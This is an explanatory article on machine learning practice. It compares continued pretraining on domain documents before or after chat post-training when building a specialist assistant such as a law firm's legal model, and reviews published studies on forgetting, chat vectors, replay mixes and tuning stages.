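# Domain Pretraining and Chat Alignment: Which to Do First When Building a Specialist Assistant

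## The two kinds of training and the orders in which they can be done

A specialist assistant is a language model that answers questions in one field, such as law, medicine or the affairs of a single company. Like a general chat assistant, it also follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses harmful requests. Few organizations can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most download an open model, one whose developer has published the weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output), and train it further on documents from the field.

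Open models typically come in two versions. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of one). A chat model is a base model that has also gone through post-training, which covers all the training that teaches it to follow instructions, converse and refuse some requests. The builder of a specialist assistant has to choose which version to train on the specialist documents. The choice matters because training on documents tends to damage chat behavior, and post-training can make the model lose some of what it learned earlier.

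A law firm might have 2 billion tokens of case files and an open model that comes in both base and chat versions. The firm wants its lawyers to be able to ask in plain words how it handled earlier disputes. It also wants the assistant to keep to word limits and refuse to help forge documents. The firm could use retrieval, in which a search program adds the relevant files to each question and the model's weights stay the same. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists retrieval as one of three ways to give a model new knowledge, along with further training and editing single facts. Retrieval can also be combined with training, and *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant for chip engineers at NVIDIA that was built with both. The firm needs to choose an order of training only if it decides to change the weights.

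### Next-token training on documents

Continued pretraining means taking an existing model and giving it more of the training that produced the base model, on new text. Papers also write "continual" or "continuous" pretraining, or "domain-adaptive pretraining" when the text comes from one field. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss measures how little probability went to the token that really came next. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, write it as

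$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[-\sum_{i}\log P(x_i\mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1};\theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, D for the collection of documents and x for one token sequence drawn from it. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

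This loss includes every token in the case files and requires no labels, so the method suits 2 billion tokens of raw text. After enough training steps, the model assigns higher probability to the firm's usual clauses, its clients' names and the way its judges reason.

### Post-training and the chat template

Training a model to predict documents does not by itself produce an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training trains the model on the second objective, using text in a special format.

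Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, but the sequence is laid out as a conversation. A chat template turns a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, into one string with markers between the turns. When a lawyer asks which cases depended on late delivery, the software writes a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces an end marker. If the software leaves out the last opening marker, the model may carry on writing the user's question. Markers differ even between chat models built on the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

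Instruction tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, trains on pairs of requests and good answers. The loss has the same form as before, with a mask:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here y are the tokens of the whole formatted conversation, and m is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for the rest. The model receives the question as input, but its errors in predicting the question do not change the weights. The mask is common but not universal. Hugging Face's training software, documented in *SFT Trainer*, applies it by default to data stored as prompts and completions, but the user has to turn it on for data stored as whole conversations.

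Preference tuning comes next in most recipes. It trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same request, either directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) assigns facts and languages to pretraining, and values and preferences to alignment. It lists domain knowledge under both pretraining and instruction tuning, so these stages are less distinct than their names suggest.

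### Why the two interfere

Both kinds of training change the same weights. When later training changes weights that an earlier task depends on, performance on the earlier task falls, which is called forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) proposed reducing it with a penalty that acts like a spring, pulling each weight back toward its old value, with more force on the weights that mattered most for the earlier task.

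Ordinary continued pretraining has nothing that pulls the model back toward its starting point, and the case files don't make up for this. They contain pleadings, contracts, letters and judgments. Depositions have questions and answers, but these are between a lawyer and a witness and lack the chat template. The files never show an assistant shortening a summary on request or declining to help with a fraud, so the loss doesn't reward the model for keeping those abilities. Training can also weaken the template's markers. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of a word in a judgment takes probability from the other tokens, including the marker that ends an assistant's turn. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, remove the template when they train a chat model on raw text,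 because raw text has no roles to mark. They expect the markers' weights to degrade, so they copy them back from the original model afterwards.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that training a chat model on the company's raw internal documents made it worse at answering questions. The post considers the possibility that a large model would change its behavior on legal documents, for example, without changing its behavior in conversation, but this did not happen. As a partial explanation, it cites earlier research which found that reinforcement learning changes only small parts of a network, so the resulting behavior may not survive a large amount of further training.

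Domain pretraining can also harm a base model. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, trained a base model on raw text from biomedicine, finance and law. In tests, the model had gained domain knowledge but was worse at answering prompted questions in biomedicine and finance, and slightly better in law. They suspect the decline occurred because text from a single field contains too few kinds of input and output.

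Chat alignment can also interfere with what a model learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores on several public language benchmarks fall during reinforcement learning, and recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text. Domain training can use the same idea, called replay, in which the developer mixes general text or chat data into the domain documents to help the model retain its earlier abilities. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, calls such methods widely used and often effective. The law firm would have to find or make its replay data, since developers of open models seldom publish what they trained on.

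### The two orders and the three repairs

*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) describes two orders. In the base-first order, the firm continues pretraining the base model on its case files and then post-trains the result. In the chat-first order, it continues pretraining the finished chat model on the same files.

The base-first order teaches chat behavior last, so no later training can erode it. But the firm cannot repeat the developer's post-training. Jindal and colleagues note that Meta used 10 million hand-annotated examples for its LLaMA 3 chat model and that the major developers do not share such data. A smaller effort can still produce a usable assistant. Liu and colleagues post-trained their chip-design model on 128,000 general chat examples and about 1,400 from the domain.

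In the chat-first order, the firm starts with all the behavior it wants, but domain pretraining usually removes a good part of it. If that behavior survived, the firm would need no further step. Liu and colleagues also tried this order and judged the resulting model useless for their tasks. Sometimes a firm has no choice, because the developer has published no base version of the model. Yamaguchi and colleagues list several such model families, including Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4.

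Three repairs can restore lost behavior or stand in for full post-training:

- Adding a weight difference: the firm subtracts the original base model's weights from the original chat model's and adds the result to its adapted base model.
- Averaging weights: it blends the adapted chat model, weight by weight, with the chat model it started from.
- Retraining: it gives the adapted model, from either order, a new round of training in conversation.

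The difference in the first repair is the chat delta, which Huang and colleagues call a chat vector and Jindal and colleagues call an instruction residual. The domain delta is the weights after continued pretraining on the case files minus the weights before it. The idea of treating such differences as portable skills comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which showed that adding them to a model can add abilities and subtracting them can remove some. In the second repair, the merge coefficient is the adapted model's share of the merge. A value of 0 gives the firm its old chat model, 1 gives it the adapted model unchanged, and the useful values lie in between.

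Most of this research tests whether a model still follows instructions using IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its roughly 500 prompts contain 25 types of instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Some scores count each instruction the model followed, while others count only the prompts in which it followed all of them. Both can use a strict or a looser standard, so two IFEval scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. The test suits the law firm's concern about word limits, but it doesn't measure legal knowledge or refusals, so a model could keep its whole score while losing its safety behavior.

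### Where the default sequence comes from

The usual recipe puts domain text first, instructions second and preferences last. It combines two pieces of work with different aims. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and product reviews. They then trained it on labeled examples for eight classification tasks. The extra pretraining helped most when the new text was very different from RoBERTa's original training data. The score for classifying the purpose of citations in scientific papers rose from 63.0 to 75.4, but the score for sorting news by topic stayed at 93.9. Extra pretraining on text from an irrelevant domain mostly made the model worse than no extra pretraining. The four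 collections held between 2.1 and 8.1 billion tokens, so the law firm's files are about the size of the smallest.

The second piece is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3. They first trained it on answers that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then had labelers rank several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

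By 2023 the two kinds of training formed a standard pipeline. *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software toolkit, lists four stages in order: domain adaptation, task adaptation, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither founding work had tested the reverse order. RoBERTa had no conversational behavior to lose, and OpenAI's team had no domain collection to add. Domain training first therefore became the default before there was evidence for it. Huang and colleagues ran a chat-first model as one of their baselines in 2023, and Jindal and colleagues believed in 2024 that theirs was the first systematic study of the order.

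### Domain adaptation and language adaptation

Much of that evidence concerns new languages. Huang and colleagues worked mainly on Traditional Chinese, and Yamaguchi and colleagues on seven languages including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained chat models on German medical text, which combines a new domain with a language other than English. The training loss is the same in all these cases, but the law firm's situation differs in several respects.

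One difference between adapting a model to a new language and adapting it to specialist English is vocabulary. Models split text in poorly covered languages into many small tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Amharic takes 3.48 times as many processing steps with Qwen2.5's standard vocabulary as with an expanded one. Developers therefore add thousands of new tokens, whose weights the model has to learn almost from scratch. Specialist English needs new tokens far less. Liu and colleagues added about 9,000 chip-design tokens and reduced the token count by only 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

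The amount of available chat data also differs. Yamaguchi and colleagues found only 472 hand-written Burmese instruction examples in a well-known multilingual collection. With so few, ordinary post-training in Burmese is nearly impossible, which is why language researchers turned to repairs that need no chat data. The law firm can use the large public chat collections in English. Its assistant also has to refuse in the same language as the original chat model, whereas an assistant in a new language has to transfer what the original model learned about refusing.

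New tokens and an unfamiliar script probably disturb a model more than case files would, but Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only the input and output weights and the two layers at each end of the network, which should do less harm than training every weight. Because these differences have opposite effects, results from language adaptation are good evidence that a given repair can work, but weaker evidence of how much behavior the law firm's model would lose or recover.

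## Choosing whether to start from the base model or the chat model

The law firm can train either the base or the chat version of its open model. The closest published test of this choice is by Jindal and colleagues, who continued pretraining both versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on the same text. Their scores favor the base model, as long as the developer adds the chat delta afterwards. However, one score favors the chat model, and some of the paper's general conclusions are broader than its experiments support.

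### The comparison on Llama 3

Jindal and colleagues wanted training text that the models could not have seen before, so they scraped about 2 million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024. The articles averaged 650 tokens. They packed several into each sequence of 4,096 tokens and masked them from one another, so that the model could not use one article to predict the next. They trained each version on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens. They then added the chat delta to the adapted base models, with no further training, and tested those as well.

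The table gives the scores, in percent, after 1 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version that requires more reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

| Test | Original chat model | Adapted chat model | Adapted base model | Adapted base model plus chat delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 35.3 | 22.6 | 9.8 | 37.5 |
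| IFEval, single instructions, loose | 53.4 | 41.0 | 20.1 | 57.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, flexible format | 75.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, strict format | 75.0 | 55.4 | 39.0 | 49.5 |

The chat model lost 12.8 points, more than a third of its strict IFEval score. It lost nearly half of that, 6.1 points, after training on just 100 million tokens, so a short domain run offers only limited protection. The adapted base model with the delta scored 2.2 points above the original chat model. With only about 500 prompts in IFEval, chance alone can move a score like this by about two points, so it is safer to read the result as a full recovery than as an improvement.

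The adapted chat model's scores fell on the tests that require it to write out an answer (IFEval, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K). On most of the tests where it only picks from given options, its scores held steady or improved, and its MMLU score rose by almost two points. This suggests that training on the news did little harm to what the model knew and more to how it responded.

The exception is GSM8K in strict format, which counts an answer only if it is in the prescribed format. Adding the delta left this score at about 50, against 75 for the original chat model, while the flexible score recovered almost completely. The model could still solve the problems but often failed to format the answer as required. Training the base model on 100 million tokens of news had lowered its strict score from 49.2 to 34.0 but its flexible score by only 1.4 points. The news apparently weakened the base model's existing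 tendency to format answers correctly, and the delta did not restore it. The adapted chat model was ahead on the strict score at all three training sizes. This would matter to a firm whose software reads a date or a case number from a fixed place in each answer.

### What the comparison left out

Jindal and colleagues conclude that continuing to pretrain the base model and then instruction-tuning it preserves both domain knowledge and instruction following. They gave each of their adapted base models the chat delta instead of new instruction tuning, so they did not test that sequence. As support, they cite the section on DocChat, which the chip company Cerebras built from the Llama 3 base model to answer questions about documents. Adding the Llama 3 chat delta raised DocChat's strict IFEval score from 20.9 to 32.9. But DocChat gained its document skill from instruction tuning, without prior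 domain pretraining, and the reported tests do not include questions about documents.

The 2024 paper also doesn't test what the models learned from the news articles. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing an order, because the purpose of domain pretraining is to add knowledge. The scores can't show whether the chat-first model absorbed the articles as well as the base model did, or better, or whether adding the delta disturbed some of what the base model had learned. They also don't establish the paper's suggestion that base models resist forgetting. The base model's strict IFEval score stayed between 8.7 and 9.8 throughout, but it had very little instruction-following ability to lose.

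There is even less evidence for other models. The abstract of the 2025 workshop version, *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*, describes an evaluation on Llama and Qwen models under domain shifts of up to 1 billion tokens. In the 2024 experiments, Jindal and colleagues trained only Llama 3 on the news data. For Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, they exchanged deltas between two generations of a 1.5-billion-weight model. The older generation's delta raised the newer base model's strict IFEval score only from 17.7 to 18.9, while the newer chat model scored 22.0. They acknowledge that the method is less dependable at this size.

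News is also a mild test, because it uses ordinary vocabulary and open models have seen a lot of similar text. Pleadings and contracts are probably less similar to the model's training data, so training on them may change the weights more. In that case, the chat-first model would forget more, and the delta might also fit the adapted base model less well.

Saving computation is a weaker reason to use the delta than it first appears. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned Without the Cost* (2025), a post about the workshop version, Jindal writes that conventional instruction tuning needs nearly 2,000 times as much computation. The 2024 calculation behind a figure of this size compares tuning on 25 million examples of 8,192 tokens each with continued pretraining on 100 million tokens. A smaller team would not attempt tuning on that scale. Even at that length, the 128,000 general chat examples that Liu and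 colleagues used for their chip-design assistant would total about 1 billion tokens, half as many as in the law firm's files. Good examples are harder for the firm to obtain than computing time.

### Why another study found less forgetting

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found only low to moderate forgetting after domain pretraining. They compared models question by question, because an average can hide losses: a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. Their measure of forgetting is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They count changes in the opposite direction as backward transfer. Since a model can also get a multiple-choice question right by luck, they subtract the forgetting that guessing would produce:

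$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\;0\right)$$

F is the observed forgetting, the two a values are accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options per question. The fraction is the estimated share of questions the model first got right by guessing, and the factor after it is the chance of a wrong answer after training. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent on four-option questions, the correction subtracts 2 percentage points from F.

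They applied this measure to Qwen2.5 base models and the specialist versions that the Qwen team made by further pretraining them on code or mathematics. The four code models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, forgot the answers to between 6.4 and 8.0 percent of the questions. The code model with 7 billion weights forgot 7.6 percent, about an eighth of those the base model could answer. It also learned the answers to another 6.2 percent, so its average score hardly changed. The mathematics model forgot more, 12.9 percent overall and 20.0 percent in a group of subjects that includes law, history and philosophy.

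These results are compatible with the collapse in Jindal and colleagues' chat model, because the two studies differ in three respects:

- Starting model: the Qwen team started from base models, which had no chat behavior to lose.
- Data: they trained on very large collections of code and mathematics from the web, where Jindal and colleagues used at most 1 billion tokens of news.
- Measure: Harmon and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and showed the base models worked examples of the answer format first. IFEval gives no such help, because following the instruction is the thing it measures.

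The choice of measure probably matters most. In another test, Harmon and colleagues asked the code models the questions through a chat template, without worked examples, and the forgetting now looked large. A code model asked who had been president of the United States might reply and then go on writing code, with the answer somewhere inside it. Much of the knowledge was still there but harder to get out. Jindal and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with MMLU scores intact and IFEval scores much lower. A developer who checks an adapted chat model only with multiple-choice questions can therefore miss most of the damage.

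Starting from the base model has its own drawback, because the later instruction tuning can make the model forget things it knew. When the Qwen team instruction-tuned the code model with 7 billion weights, the model forgot 10.9 percent of the answers, more than it had during domain pretraining, and gained 9.3 percent. The questions covered general subjects, so they don't measure how much the model forgot about programming.

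### Do base models know more about a domain?

If instruction tuning makes a model forget some facts, the base version might be the better one to teach new facts. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, compared the base and chat versions of six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took sentences from scientific papers on artificial intelligence, social physics, population biology and economics, and cut each one off before a technical term. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the right continuation is "Replay". The score is the right term's rank in the model's list of likely next words, so a term near the top scores well regardless of the probability the model gives it.

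The base versions generally did better than the chat versions. The gap was large for Llama 2 and Mistral, both with about 7 billion weights, and small or occasionally reversed for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. In *Domain adapting LLMs*, a post about his research, Yıldız takes this to mean that instruction tuning makes models better at following instructions in conversation at the expense of factual knowledge.

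That reading may be too strong. A base model is trained to do tasks like finishing a sentence from a paper, while a chat model has since learned to do something else. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the comparison. Results differ on question-answering tests. Before any training on news, Llama 3's chat version scored 63.8 on MMLU and its base version 62.1. For Llama 3.1, Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning lost 7.6 percent of the answers in the group of subjects that includes law but gained 9.8 percent. Some facts seem to disappear, especially about culture and general trivia, but for recent models the difference is too small and too dependent on the test to decide the order. The stronger reason to start from the base model is that it has no chat behavior for training on domain text to damage.

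### When the starting point matters less

A team that can do thorough post-training of its own has more freedom to choose either version. The report on *Intern-S1* (2025), a scientific model built on Qwen3, describes a test with a small model. The developers fine-tuned both the base and chat versions, with and without continued pretraining first. After fine-tuning, the chat version had an advantage only in coding. The developers also worried that a chat model would produce less varied answers, which can hold back reinforcement learning, but the difference was small enough that they expected to correct it by adjusting the training settings.

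The Intern-S1 developers concluded that a chat model is an acceptable starting point if supervised tuning and reinforcement learning follow. This does not conflict with Jindal and colleagues' result, because their adapted chat model had no such training afterwards. To explain the coding result, the Intern-S1 developers guess that a new round of post-training can bring out abilities the base model already had, whichever version it starts from, but that a team starting from the base model has to reteach anything new that the original post-training taught.

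### Four questions, in order

The team can answer the first two questions below using only public information and a realistic assessment of its own resources. The third requires counting the documents. The fourth requires an experiment, but its answer can make the other three irrelevant.

#### Is a base checkpoint published?

If the base model has not been released, the base-first order is impossible, and so is the chat delta, which needs both versions. *Domain Adaptation for Instruction Tuned LLMs* attributes the decision not to release base models to developers' concern about the risks of models without post-training. The remaining options are to protect the chat model while training it or to leave its weights unchanged. Training without protection can severely damage the model's performance. In *IKnow* (2025), next-token training of all the weights in a small Llama chat model cut its score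 on one question-answering test from 34.7 to 0.2 but barely changed its score on another.

#### Could the team reproduce the post-training?

The team should list which of the chat model's abilities its users need. For current models, the list usually includes long reasoning and tool use, where the model writes commands, such as database searches, for other software to run. These abilities are harder to reproduce than a polite tone. Intern-S1's reinforcement learning stage alone covered more than 1,000 tasks.

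Post-training for reasoning also accounts for more of a model's ability than ordinary instruction tuning does. Harmon and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama base model with 8 billion weights. Ordinary instruction tuning corrected the answers to 19.3 percent of the math questions, while training on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, corrected 35.0 percent.

A team that can match the original post-training can start from either version. Most teams cannot, so if the base model is available, they should train it on domain text first and then add the chat delta. They should check the resulting model's reasoning and tool use separately before relying on it, because Jindal and colleagues tested neither tool use nor a model trained for long reasoning.

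#### How many domain tokens are there?

Doll and colleagues trained eight chat models on German medical text, averaged each model's weights with those of its original, and tracked the gains. An AI judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90 percent of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took a median of 3.5 billion to reach 90 percent of its own. This suggests that the models learned the style of medical writing before most of the medical knowledge, but the difference in speed narrowly missed statistical significance, and the estimates for single models are very uncertain.

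Doll and colleagues fitted curves that rise quickly and then level off. If the exam-question curve applied elsewhere, 2 billion tokens would give roughly 73 percent of the possible gain in factual accuracy, and 100 million only about 6 percent. Yet training on 100 million tokens of news lowered the Llama 3 chat model's IFEval score by 6 points. Training on a small collection can therefore harm a chat model well before it brings most of the benefit. None of these studies establishes a minimum, but a team with less than a few hundred million tokens has a weak case for continued pretraining from either the base or the chat model.

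Gururangan and colleagues' results suggest that the text should also be new to the model. When Yıldız continued pretraining GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the model became worse at predicting other articles from the same subject areas, probably because it had already learned similar text well. It improved when the pretraining continued on scientific papers instead.

#### Would retrieval or instruction tuning alone be enough?

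Retrieval suits questions whose answers appear in a few documents. The firm can update the collection the same day, and a lawyer can check the source. The firm can also limit each search to the files a particular lawyer may see. Training doesn't allow this control, because anyone who uses the model can draw on whatever it has learned.

Instruction tuning alone can be enough when users supply the document and need the model to work with it. *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (2024) compared two ways of using unlabeled text from a task. Training two base models on questions and answers that another model had written from the text raised their scores by an average of 37.7 points, while continued pretraining on the raw text raised them by 4.5. Part of that difference must come from teaching base models how to answer at all. The tests included tasks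 such as deciding whether a contract supports a statement, where the contract comes with the question, so they provide little evidence about how well the models remember facts from training.

Raw text is more valuable when the material is unfamiliar to the model. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Basque text raised accuracy by up to 12 points when the training included no Basque instructions. It added little when the starting model had already been adapted to Basque.

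### The law firm's choice

The firm can do domain pretraining before or after chat alignment, but it can't do post-training on the developer's scale. Its 2 billion tokens are enough for continued pretraining to teach the model some of what is in the files, though perhaps not all of it. However, continued pretraining on half that many tokens cut the Llama 3 chat model's IFEval score by more than a third.

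The firm should still begin with retrieval and the unchanged chat model. The lawyers mostly want to know how the firm handled earlier disputes, and those answers are in particular files. Testing the system on a hundred or so of the lawyers' real questions would show where it fails. If the search misses the right files, the firm should improve the search. If the model receives the right files but misinterprets the firm's shorthand, or cannot identify patterns across hundreds of disputes, training may be justified. The firm should then continue pretraining the base model, add the chat delta and keep the retrieval system.

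A trial on 100 million tokens, a twentieth of the files, would test this choice with little compute. Jindal and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per weight per token. At that rate, training a model with 8 billion weights would take about 11 hours on one of the A100 processors they used, running at 40 percent of its top speed, compared with about 214 hours for the full set of files. The firm could train both versions and compare the adapted chat model with the adapted base model plus the delta. The comparison should cover word limits, refusals and fixed answer formats. It should also include questions about the files themselves, which the published experiment did not test.

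The firm should train the chat model instead if the base checkpoint is unavailable, which is the clearest case. It should also do so if the trial shows that the delta fails to restore something the lawyers depend on, such as the commands the model sends to the document search, while a carefully trained chat model keeps it. If the firm hired a team that could run large-scale post-training, the order would matter much less, and the chat model would be the better start wherever its developer had taught it skills that the new team could not. With 50 million tokens instead of 2 billion, the firm should not continue pretraining either version. It could work on retrieval instead and, if the lawyers need answers in a particular form, do a small amount of instruction tuning.

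## Adapting the base model first and instruction-tuning it afterwards

The base-first order has three training stages: continued pretraining on domain text, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) documented all three in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, their report on two legal models. They started from Mistral AI's open Mixtral models, with 54 and 141 billion weights. They had hundreds of times as much text as the law firm, but the firm would face the same decisions in the same order.

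### The procedure, with SaulLM as the example

#### Domain corpus

Colombo and colleagues collected about 520 billion tokens of English legal text before cleaning. Legal web pages made up 400 billion of these, and the rest included court opinions, statutes, company filings and European Parliament debates. Many documents were PDF files, and extracting text from a PDF tends to leave page numbers in the middle of sentences. The team used rules to remove the page numbers, deleted near-duplicates and dropped documents with a perplexity above 1,500. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so it is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty and very high when the text is garbled.

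A law firm's scanned files have the same faults. If the cleaning fails, the adapted model will probably reproduce them, for example by interrupting a clause with a page number. A developer can check for this by asking the model to continue a few contracts.

Filters can also remove too much. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model that Cisco made by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1. The team reduced 4 tebibytes of scraped material to 5.1 billion tokens. A standard English-language filter would have discarded descriptions of software flaws, because these are full of code and abbreviations. The team had a language model label 1,000 sampled documents as good or bad, compared the labels with each filter's decisions, and abandoned most of the rule-based filters. The firm could use the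 same check to see whether a filter discards docket sheets or fee schedules.

#### Replay share

SaulLM's training mix contained about 2 percent general text, from Wikipedia, the question site StackExchange and the code site GitHub. It also contained 5 percent mathematics, because an earlier, smaller SaulLM had reasoned poorly. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), a report on a Chinese legal model, describes a mix of 80 percent general text and 20 percent legal text. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, reports that many developers of legal models mix in general text to limit forgetting, but developers have not settled on a standard share.

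Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared several ratios of general to medical text in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*. They trained OpenLlama-3B, a base model with 3 billion weights, on 50 billion tokens each time. Its average on four medical tests was 37.4 percent with medical text alone, 37.5 with one general token for every ten medical ones, 39.5 with two, and 38.7 with three. At the best-scoring ratio, the law firm would add about 400 million general tokens to its 2 billion.

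Scores on general tests fall when there is too little replay. Kassianik and colleagues filtered their corpus to contain only cybersecurity text and saw MMLU drop from 61.7 to 59.3. Replay also uses up the training budget, so domain scores stop improving if there is too much of it.

#### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of training (the warm-up) and then lower it gradually (the decay). A base model's original training typically ends at a low rate, so developers have to raise it again for continued pretraining.

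The best peak learning rate depends on the model. Guo and colleagues found that a rate of 0.0003 suited a model with 1.1 billion weights but damaged the general abilities of OpenLlama-3B, which did best at 0.00003. The smaller model failed to learn the medical material at that lower rate. A rate that is too high therefore lowers scores on general tests, while one that is too low leaves domain scores almost unchanged. Colombo and colleagues used 0.00002 for SaulLM.

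They also saved some of their best data for the end of the decay, a phase called annealing. A collection of legal instructions helped more in this phase than in the later instruction tuning, while repetitive synthetic instructions did harm. However, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that models respond better to later tuning if they are pretrained without decay. The firm could save a copy of the model just before the decay begins, instruction-tune both that copy and the decayed model, and compare them.

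#### Continued pretraining

Colombo and colleagues packed their documents into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Kassianik and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens and held back 1 percent of their corpus as test text. If the loss on the held-back text starts to rise while the training loss still falls, the model is memorizing the training documents and the run should stop.

The base model also limits what this stage can achieve. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) found that longer original pretraining of OLMo 2 models led to better results after continued pretraining on mathematics.

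#### Instruction tuning

Colombo and colleagues used about 1 million general instructions and legal conversations written by Mixtral's chat models. In a typical conversation, a user asks about a legal document, the assistant restates the question with details such as the document's date, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning. They halved the learning rate to 0.00001 and went through the data only once, since this gave the best results.

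Developers disagree about whether instruction tuning should teach domain facts. When Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues turned Cisco's model into an assistant, they left new cybersecurity knowledge to pretraining because earlier research had linked new facts in fine-tuning to made-up answers (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025). Colombo and colleagues attribute part of SaulLM's improvement to their legal tuning data. These positions are compatible if the legal examples mostly train the model to reason about material it already knows.

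Poorly chosen instruction-tuning data can lower knowledge scores compared with the adapted base model, or inflate them. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched public tuning sets for questions from their own tests. One cybersecurity set contained exact copies of 83 percent of the questions in two of those tests, so a model tuned on it would have looked far more capable than it was.

#### Preference tuning

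For the last stage, Colombo and colleagues used DPO at a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the pretraining rate. They combined public preference data with invented legal scenarios, for which a Mixtral chat model picked the better answers. The tuned model improved on most legal tasks but got worse at some tasks that involve interpreting texts. The team found that its responses had often become wordier, so the scoring program could no longer find the answer in them. A firm that extracts case numbers from responses would run into the same problem, and can check for it by comparing response lengths before and after this stage.

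### What the domain text contributed

SaulLM scored higher than GPT-4 and the official Mixtral chat models on LegalBench-Instruct, a test of legal reasoning. SaulLM also had legal examples in both tuning stages, so that comparison alone can't show that the pretraining helped. Colombo and colleagues therefore gave the original Mixtral-54B the same instruction and preference tuning without the legal pretraining. SaulLM was about 7 percent better than this control, with gains in all five categories of legal task.

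Because of the control, this is some of the best evidence that pretraining adds something that instruction tuning on the same subject does not. However, the corpus was more than 200 times the size of the law firm's, and the training loss was still falling when the run ended.

Foundation-Sec-8B is a closer match in scale. After pretraining on 5.1 billion tokens, its accuracy at identifying the type of weakness behind a reported software flaw rose from 63.0 to 72.0 percent, slightly above Llama 3.1 70B. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats rose from 62.3 to 66.2 percent. Two broader security tests showed no gain. The pretraining helped most where the test closely resembled the documents, so the firm's gains should be larger on tasks that use its own files than on a bar exam.

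### The stability gap

Guo and colleagues measured OpenLlama-3B's medical scores every 5 billion tokens. The scores fell over the first 5 billion and then recovered, ending above their starting point. The researchers call this drop the stability gap, a term from earlier work on image models. They found the same V-shaped curve in legal training and in general English.

Throughout the medical run, the model's perplexity on encyclopedia articles about medicine fell steadily. It was getting better at predicting medical text while getting worse at medical questions. Guo and colleagues explain this by dividing each training update into two parts:

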